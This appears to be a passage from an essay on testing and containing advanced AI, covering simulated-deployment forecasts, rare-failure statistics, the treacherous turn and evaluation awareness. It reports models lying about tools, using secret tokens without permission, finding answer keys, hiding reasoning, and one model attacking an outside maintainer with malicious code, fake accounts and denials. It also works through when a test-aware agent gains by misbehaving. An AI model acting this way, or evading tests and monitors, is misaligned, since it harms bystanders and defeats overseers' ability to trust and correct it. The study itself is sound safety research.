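Containment depends less on understanding the system than one might expect, because many barriers work whatever the system is thinking. *Risks and mitigation strategies* recommends "dumb" precautions for this reason. A superintelligence might defeat an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. The keepers can trust the wall because of what they know about walls and limbs, without any theory of the system's mind.

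The keepers can also contain a superintelligence without understanding its motives if they assume the worst. *Guidelines* starts from the thesis that an advanced AI will pursue instrumental goals such as survival, resources and copies of itself. If the thesis is wrong, the keepers have only built a stronger box than they needed.

Assuming the worst about the system's abilities is harder, because the worst case is a system that finds every flaw. Babcock and colleagues call for research into how good a system of a given intelligence would be at finding particular types of flaw. But nobody can estimate a system's chance of finding a type of flaw that nobody has thought of. The people running the test may be no better at listing the ways the system could escape than Yudkowsky's eleventh-century householder was at listing the ways to cool a house.

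Limiting what the system learns about the outside world poses the same difficulty. *Risks and mitigation strategies* notes that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from any question people ask it. People could not measure how much they had revealed, because they would have to draw the same inferences themselves.

In these cases, the people running the test mostly lack knowledge of the test environment, which includes its software, its hardware, the surrounding physics and their own weaknesses. A theory of the system's mind would help them guess which escape route it might try, but it would reveal a route they didn't know about only if it were detailed enough to include what the system had discovered. Proofs about the environment's software can rule out some escape routes without such a theory, but only those the proofs cover.

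The open connection in Anthropic's tests was an ordinary fault that an ordinary check could have caught. Fixing such faults makes tests of present systems safer, but it provides little evidence that the same test environment would hold a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can invent a security system "that he himself cannot break". If testers attack their own environment and fail to get through, they learn only that it can hold something about as clever as they are.

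## How well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour in use

Even if a system can't escape its test environment, its keepers still have to infer from its behaviour there what it will do after release. That inference can fail badly, as it did with the file-deleting program, where the run from 27 gave no information about 28. Developers of language models can check such inferences, because they release new models every few months and can compare their forecasts with what happens. The best evidence of this kind comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave by running it on conversations that people had already had with an older one.

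### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Settle on a list of categories and a way of grading each one, then count how often each occurs in the replies. These rates are the forecasts.
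5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The new model is an exact copy of the system that OpenAI will release, and the simulation is made from other people's old conversations. The researchers used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to recognise misbehaviour, with written instructions for each category. Each replay covers only one reply, so it cannot show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long exchange. In early experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

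Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, third-party software that calls the models, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and 9 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

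The researchers forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. They filed a first set before the release in March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the forecasts. But such forecasts are meant to inform the decision to release a model, and the final set came too late to do that for GPT-5.4.

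Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How the forecasts turned out

Across three launches, the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The replays were right in all five cases where only one method was. Three of those five concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures by any of the models and so gave no forecast. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

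In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 combinations of category and launch, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common with every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and about 0.87 for using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

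The main registered test had a similar result. It scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the real outcome, and on average the replays did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). They scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 20 categories, 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replays had the smaller error in eight of those. Developers mostly want warning of these large changes. The replays had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories that changed less, where an assumption of no change is hard to beat.

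The replays did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, however, Williams and colleagues found and corrected errors in the figures for both simpler methods. The corrections made both methods harder to beat, and the researchers no longer treat this result as confirming their prediction.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied greatly in quality, as these examples show. All figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

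| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools roughly tripled, almost exactly as the replays predicted. Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as though it had run a search, also tripled. But the replays had suggested that it would nearly disappear, so a developer who trusted them would have thought the problem was solved. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

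Calculator hacking is also some evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they ran their automated search on a simulated release of that model, so they could have known about it before the real release. It was the only important new kind of misalignment they knew of in these conversations, so this is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

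### Where the errors came from

Fidelity is how closely a simulated world matches the real one in the respects that affect the system's behaviour. It is hard to measure for an invented world like Cannell's, but Williams and colleagues could measure it by simulating a model that was already in use. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the resulting rates of behaviour with those in real use. Because the model and the kind of conversation were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment.

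They then replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2. The difference between the two replays showed how much error came from using older conversations. This error can cancel out the error from the simulated environment. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Most of the worst errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve users. They have since corrected this. They traced the fault by comparing rates, without a theory of why the model misbehaves.

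Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with much weaker models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The increase is small given the age of the data, though people in both periods were asking a chatbot for broadly similar kinds of help.

OpenAI now uses the method regularly. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, gives a median environment error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct. Some of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. One drawback of improving a simulation is therefore that the new version has no track record.

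### Simulating the tools of an agent

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the new model only has to write text. An agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, so testers who keep it away from the real systems have to supply realistic responses.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, using another language model to simulate the tool responses. To make these responses realistic, the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and some network services that it could read but not change. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of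 the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result depends on the judge, a version of GPT-5.4, and a more capable system might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, because the simulating model then has to guess more of the consequences. The programmers of a simulated laboratory would similarly have to guess the effects of a superintelligence's new drug.

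The forecasts have been useful for present agents. OpenAI grades agents' misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4, where 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When employees used the model, monitoring found increases similar in size to those predicted.

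OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model on 54,218 past coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read messages in the company's chat system without asking permission. The simulated runs passed for real ones 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside users give the model different work.

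A simulation can be useful without being this realistic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers meet them. Nubank does not try to reproduce real use perfectly, and tools that depend on stored records return invented responses in the correct format. The paper reports that 100 simulated conversations take less than ten minutes, and that they revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. Nubank bases its deployment decisions on trials with real customers. Like the designers of Simon's time-sharing systems, a bank can risk learning from real users, but the keepers of a dangerous superintelligence would have to rely much more on the simulation.

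### Whether a replay looks like a test

Results from a simulation may not carry over to real use if the system can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of itself and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

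In 0.018% of cases in real use, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought (the working that a model produces before it answers) that someone was testing its alignment. In tests designed to measure alignment, it did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases. The rate in the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

The match was worse for Astra's coding tasks. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original runs. Several older models had produced the original runs, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same simulated tasks was 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This result is reassuring about Astra's lead over Sol, but the exclusion removes only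 awareness that is visible in the models' text.

### What a clean test record allows

Even if a test is perfectly realistic and the system never fails in it, the keepers cannot conclude that the system will never fail in use. If the system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The keepers can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

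After 100,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the keepers would need about three billion clean trials, which is three days' worth of real use. In general, to bring the bound down to one expected failure over a given period, they would need about three times as many clean trials as there will be uses in that period.

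Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for new kinds of misalignment, using about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which might turn up less often than expected. On those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of finding every new kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. They found no new kinds. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

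OpenAI puts the practical limit for measuring a rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At lower rates, the sample contains too few cases to count. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a replay of a million conversations.

The same arithmetic applies to severity 4, the most serious category for coding agents, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received no severity 4 flags in its 54,218 tasks. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below about 1 in 18,000 tasks, provided that the monitor would have detected such a plan. OpenAI warns, about another of Astra's tests, that observing no attacks does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in the real world.

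### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities without running billions of trials. One approach uses the variation in a language model's answers to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% did so at least once, so the model had looked safe mainly because the test asked each question once.

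In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what would happen over many more queries than they had tested. They estimated each query's chance of producing a given bad behaviour, tracked how the highest of these chances grew as the number of queries increased, and extended the trend.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Using ten times as many queries has shrunk the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of about −2.67, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 60. A tester could therefore expect the behaviour after release without having seen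 it in the test. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the test.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though those may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They also assumed that the queries in the test and in use come from the same source, and they note that hostile users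 may change their approach in response to the model.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, another way to reduce the number of trials. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance in the unsafe version but a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates were as good as those from plain repetition and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

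A newer method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with a random batch of prompts and keep those that produce the most severe behaviour. They create variations of these prompts that produce behaviour at least as severe, keep the worst of the new batch, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method requires no access to a model's internals, and they needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. However, the prompts are artificial strings, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

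Eshra and colleagues' method works because an answer can be slightly too long, much too long or endless, so the search can move towards endless answers in steps. Jones and colleagues' method likewise relies on predicting the worst queries in a large test from the worst in a small one. But some systems fail without any gradual change beforehand. The imaginary chess engine plays to lose only when the prize exceeds a million dollars. It plays just as well for $900,000 as for $10, so a tester who never offered more than a million would find no trend to extrapolate.

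### From language models to a superintelligence

OpenAI's results count against a strong reading of step 4 of the argument from comprehension, the claim that modelling a system requires understanding it. Nobody can fully explain why GPT-5.4 lies about its tools, but Williams and colleagues predicted how often it does so to within 5% from a sample of its behaviour. Testers can therefore forecast a system's behaviour without understanding it, and the method doesn't require the system to be less intelligent than its testers. However, the forecasts were good when the conversations resembled real use, the environment was realistic, and the misbehaviour was common enough to count.

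Future use would probably not resemble past use. People would ask a superintelligence for things they had never asked a chatbot for, and it might face situations that no earlier system had faced. This can already matter with present models. The break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's worst known incident of this kind, grew out of difficult hacking exercises, and a replay of ordinary chats or coding tasks would contain few such situations.

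Astra's results differ in the same way. On ordinary coding tasks, about 0.06% of its runs received a flag at severity 3. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the rate on coding tasks, because the Institute measured something different from OpenAI's severity flags and Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated. Still, no single rate describes how often Astra oversteps, because the rate depends heavily on the task and the wording of the instructions.

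The worst failures may also be rare. A model that lies about its tools does so hundreds of times in every 100,000 replies, and each lie does limited harm, but a superintelligence that wanted to seize control might need to try only once. If the keepers would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attempt over the whole period of use, they would need about 3,000 independent, realistic simulations of that entire period, all without an attempt, to be 95% confident that the chance was that low. Each simulation would have to include the opportunity that would tempt the system, so somebody would have to think of that opportunity in advance, as with Cannell's simulated worlds.

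Developers can correct their forecasts of ordinary failures after release. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecast with real use, they found that they had badly underestimated calculator hacking, and they changed their simulation. If the first large error leads to a catastrophe, developers may have no chance to correct the forecast.

The keepers could practise on weaker systems, as Chalmers suggested, and apply the corrections to later ones. This should help improve the simulated environment. If the software that runs the tests differs from the software that serves users, fixing that difference should help with every later model. It is less clear that the forecasts would stay accurate. OpenAI's good results come from similar models that it built a few months apart, and a superintelligence might differ from its predecessors much more than GPT-5.4 did from GPT-5.2.

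The keepers could also count smaller offences, which occur more often. Astra's 34 flags are enough to compare with another model's 73, and a system that takes access tokens without permission is presumably more likely than others to take something bigger. If the small offences and the catastrophic one have the same cause, a fall in the rate of small ones suggests that the catastrophic one has become less likely too. But a system might also commit fewer small offences because it has become more careful, while remaining just as willing to commit a large one. The keepers would therefore need other evidence about why the system was behaving better.

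## Whether a system can tell a simulation from the real world, and what follows if it can

A system may behave well in tests because its aims are good, or because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. Running more trials does not show which explanation is right. The rule that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that real use is like another trial, but a system that recognises tests can behave perfectly in a billion of them and still do harm on its first day of real use.

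### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named this problem the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or watched and harmfully once it can succeed. He was answering the proposal to keep an AI system in a closed environment and release it only if it proves cooperative. He replied that a system that wants to help people and one that wants to be rid of them have the same reason to cooperate there, since neither can do much toward its aim until it gets out.

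A long record of safe systems might not show that the next one is safe. Bostrom imagined years in which machines became safer as they got smarter, because the early accidents came from the machines' stupidity. People would grow more confident that the trend would continue, until some system was smart enough to hide its goals.

He also described a turn that involves no pretence. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may at first find no better method than doing good work, but later discover that it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Even testers who could read all of the early system's thoughts would find no plan to betray anyone, and a test would reveal the danger only if it gave the system the option of using electrodes. The deliberate kind of turn depends instead on how likely the system thinks it is that someone is testing it.

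### How sure the system has to be

Suppose an agent gains G if it misbehaves in the real world and loses L if it misbehaves in a test, where its keepers always catch it. If it behaves, it neither gains nor loses anything. Let p be the probability it assigns to being in a test. Misbehaving then has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L).

With G = 9 and L = 1, the threshold is 90%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a test will behave, but one that is 80% sure will misbehave, and the keepers will catch it if it is in a test.

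The keepers could therefore try to control the agent by staging 19 realistic tests for every real opportunity. The agent would then be 95% sure of a test each time and behave even when the opportunity is real. But this works only if the agent has almost no clues about which situation it is in. The odds of a test start at 19 to 1, and the agent misbehaves once they fall below 9 to 1. An observation that is 2.2 times as likely in the real world as in a test would lower them to about 8.6 to 1. The keepers might easily overlook a difference that small.

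The threshold also depends on the stakes. A superintelligence might gain control of the world by misbehaving, and might lose little by being caught if it expected its keepers to replace it anyway. With G = 999 and L = 1, the threshold is 99.9%, and the keepers would need more than 999 tests for every real opportunity even if they left no clues.

People who favour simulated tests can reply that a system unable to tell a simulation from the real world must behave the same way in both. For an exact copy this is close to a logical truth, since the same program with the same inputs does the same thing, apart from chance. The reply holds even if the system's aims are bad or unknown. If the agent is 80% sure in both situations that it is being tested, it misbehaves in both, and its keepers find out before they release it. They could still miss very rare misbehaviour, or misbehaviour in situations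 they never staged. Otherwise the reply is sound, provided the system really cannot tell the difference.

### Soares on fooling a superintelligence

Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky, thinks keepers could not realistically maintain that condition against a superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine that slow and rather stupid aliens are running a copy of the reader's mind through one simulated world after another, and to consider how the copy would know when it had reached the real world.

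Soares suggests several clues a mind could use to recognize the real world. It is the first world the mind encounters that is large enough to explain where the mind and its keepers came from. It is also the first with far more computing power than the mind uses, which the mind could check by experimenting on moving fluids, for example. A superintelligence that traded on a stock market might see a billion human-level trades in response within a day, which its keepers could not easily invent. Soares adds, with less confidence, that the laws of physics may be simpler than the often arbitrary rules of an artificial world such as Minecraft.

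Soares leaves open the possibility of deception in principle, since the keepers could intercept each check and plant a false memory that it had succeeded. But a suspicious system could use its supposed computing power to factor a very large number, then make many of its other thoughts and actions depend on the factors. If the factors were false, errors would appear throughout its thinking, and the keepers would have to find and repair every one while the system kept getting smarter. Soares concludes that anyone who had mastered a mind to that degree could build one that didn't need to be fooled.

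Soares thus requires understanding for a different purpose than steps 3 and 4 of the argument from comprehension do. The keepers can run a superintelligence without understanding it, but he thinks they would have to understand it very well to deceive it. Deception doesn't always require such understanding, since a conjuror can fool an audience without knowing any neuroscience. But a conjuror performs each trick briefly, for people of ordinary intelligence who don't get to examine the props afterwards.

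A better objection is that only a system with wide access to the world can get these clues. Developers could restrict what the system sees in use instead of enlarging the simulation. If it receives only separate text questions and keeps no memory between them, a test can copy nearly everything it would meet. OpenAI's replayed conversations came close to this. But such a system cannot do most of the work people would want from a superintelligence, and developers already let much weaker agents work on the open internet.

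### The July 2026 incident

Present systems can make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The internet connection was real, and Anthropic says the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst of the nine runs that went out of bounds, the model turned to an open-source software project whose maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the exercise.

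Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the model denied it and rewrote its history to look harmless. Throughout, it called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters the designers had invented. AISI (2026) later reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

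Evaluation awareness is a system's belief that it is being tested. It is easy to confuse with simulation awareness, which is a system's belief, true or false, that the people and services it deals with are simulated. Mythos 5 knew that it was in a hacking exercise, but it was wrong about whether the people were simulated, and it showed no sign of suspecting that anyone would judge how it treated them.

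### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The obvious explanation for Mythos 5's attack is that it thought no real person would suffer. In research for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real.

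They used each version of the summary in two ways. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model invented the outside world's responses, so nobody was at risk. In others, they stopped the task and asked the first model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

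Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

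Evidence against a simulation changed Mythos 5's answers but did not make its attacks less common. If a belief in simulation had been driving the attacks, they should have become less common, so the talk of simulation looks more like an excuse than a cause. The model's reasons were also poor. It inferred that the maintainer was artificial from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. It argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. It sometimes took agreement between independent sources as a sign of an elaborate fake.

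Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its tasks, though they had no details of the training to confirm this. Many attacks may have involved no such reasoning, because explicit thoughts about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

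### One hundred invented exercises

The researchers next placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had an approved target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, which gave the model an incentive to go through a third party instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
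| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The incident was therefore not a fluke, at least for models in hacking exercises. The low figures should be read with care because models held back for different reasons. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect limited skill more than restraint.

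Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might not have carried out the attacks on the real internet, though they still broke the rules it had been given for the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. Statements that tool results were fabricated became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If that continues, researchers will be able to study fewer new models this way.

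The good scores of Anthropic's newer models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment (whether it keeps to its intended aims and limits) in only 2% of runs. The newer models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better aims and how much from better guesses that the exercise was a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

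### Two opposite errors

Whether believing it is in a simulation makes a system safer depends on the system's goals. The hostile agent from the threshold example, with G = 9 and L = 1, behaves if it is 95% sure that its surroundings are simulated, because misbehaving then has an expected value of 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.5.

A considerate agent wants to finish its task without hurting anyone real. It values finishing the task at 1 and counts harm to a real person as a loss of 10. Breaking into a stranger's computer would finish the task. If the agent is also 95% sure it is in a simulation, attacking has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it attacks. When both agents are only 50% sure, each does the opposite. The hostile agent misbehaves because it expects to gain 4, and the considerate agent refrains because it expects to lose 4.

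A test can therefore lead the keepers to think a system is safer or more dangerous than it is. The system may behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and the people in them aren't real.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures either error as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In the paper's example, a system schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developers will accept up to 10% in use. If other evidence puts the difference at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the system fails the standard it seemed to meet.

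They also prove that an overall score cannot show whether a system behaves differently in tests. Suppose half the cases in an evaluation look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A system that misbehaves in every test-like case and in no others scores 50%, and so does a system that misbehaves in half the cases of each kind. Evaluators have to measure the two kinds of case separately to tell these systems apart.

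Excusing bad behaviour whenever a system says its surroundings are simulated would be a mistake. The considerate agent would hurt real people if it mistook them for simulations, and OpenAI occasionally found systems making this error in its employees' real tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web research test from the form of the questions, found the answer key and used it. Its score then measured its skill at identifying tests as well as at research.

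### How often systems suspect a test

A system may suspect a test because the environment looks artificial or because the task itself is suspicious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two. They had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. To check whether the environment looked real, they took real coding sessions from their own institute and ran the same tasks in the simulation. When shown one session of each kind, the models could hardly tell them apart, and the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

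The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than the real sessions did. Across all the scenarios, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned unprompted 36.3% of the time that it might be in a test. A preview version of Opus 4.5 did so 17.1% of the time.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid if its task makes the model suspect it is being tested, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. This is the earlier reply again, and it holds if real use includes such tasks and gives the model no better evidence about whether they are real. Those conditions may not hold. If developers rarely put models in charge of sensitive safety research, a model given that job may reasonably suspect a test. But after doing the job for months, it might have good evidence that the job was real.

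AISI's later measurements are higher, though they come from different tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, so the 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 nearly always recognised the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

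Such counts include only the suspicions that a model writes down. According to the same story, recent models are better at leaving chosen topics out of their reasoning when told to. Astra can also solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model that can solve a hard problem silently can presumably suspect a test silently too, and readings of models' internal activity suggest that models already recognize tests much more often than they write it down.

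### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The keepers can know how often a system suspects a test without knowing how that suspicion changes its behavior. cheema (2026) raises this complaint about Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audits of the model, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds little or nothing in the company's report about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

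Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't gives weak evidence about the effect of suspicion. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models innocent instructions in hazardous scenes, such as mixing a solution from bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. In some settings a model only had to say or plan what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the rest.

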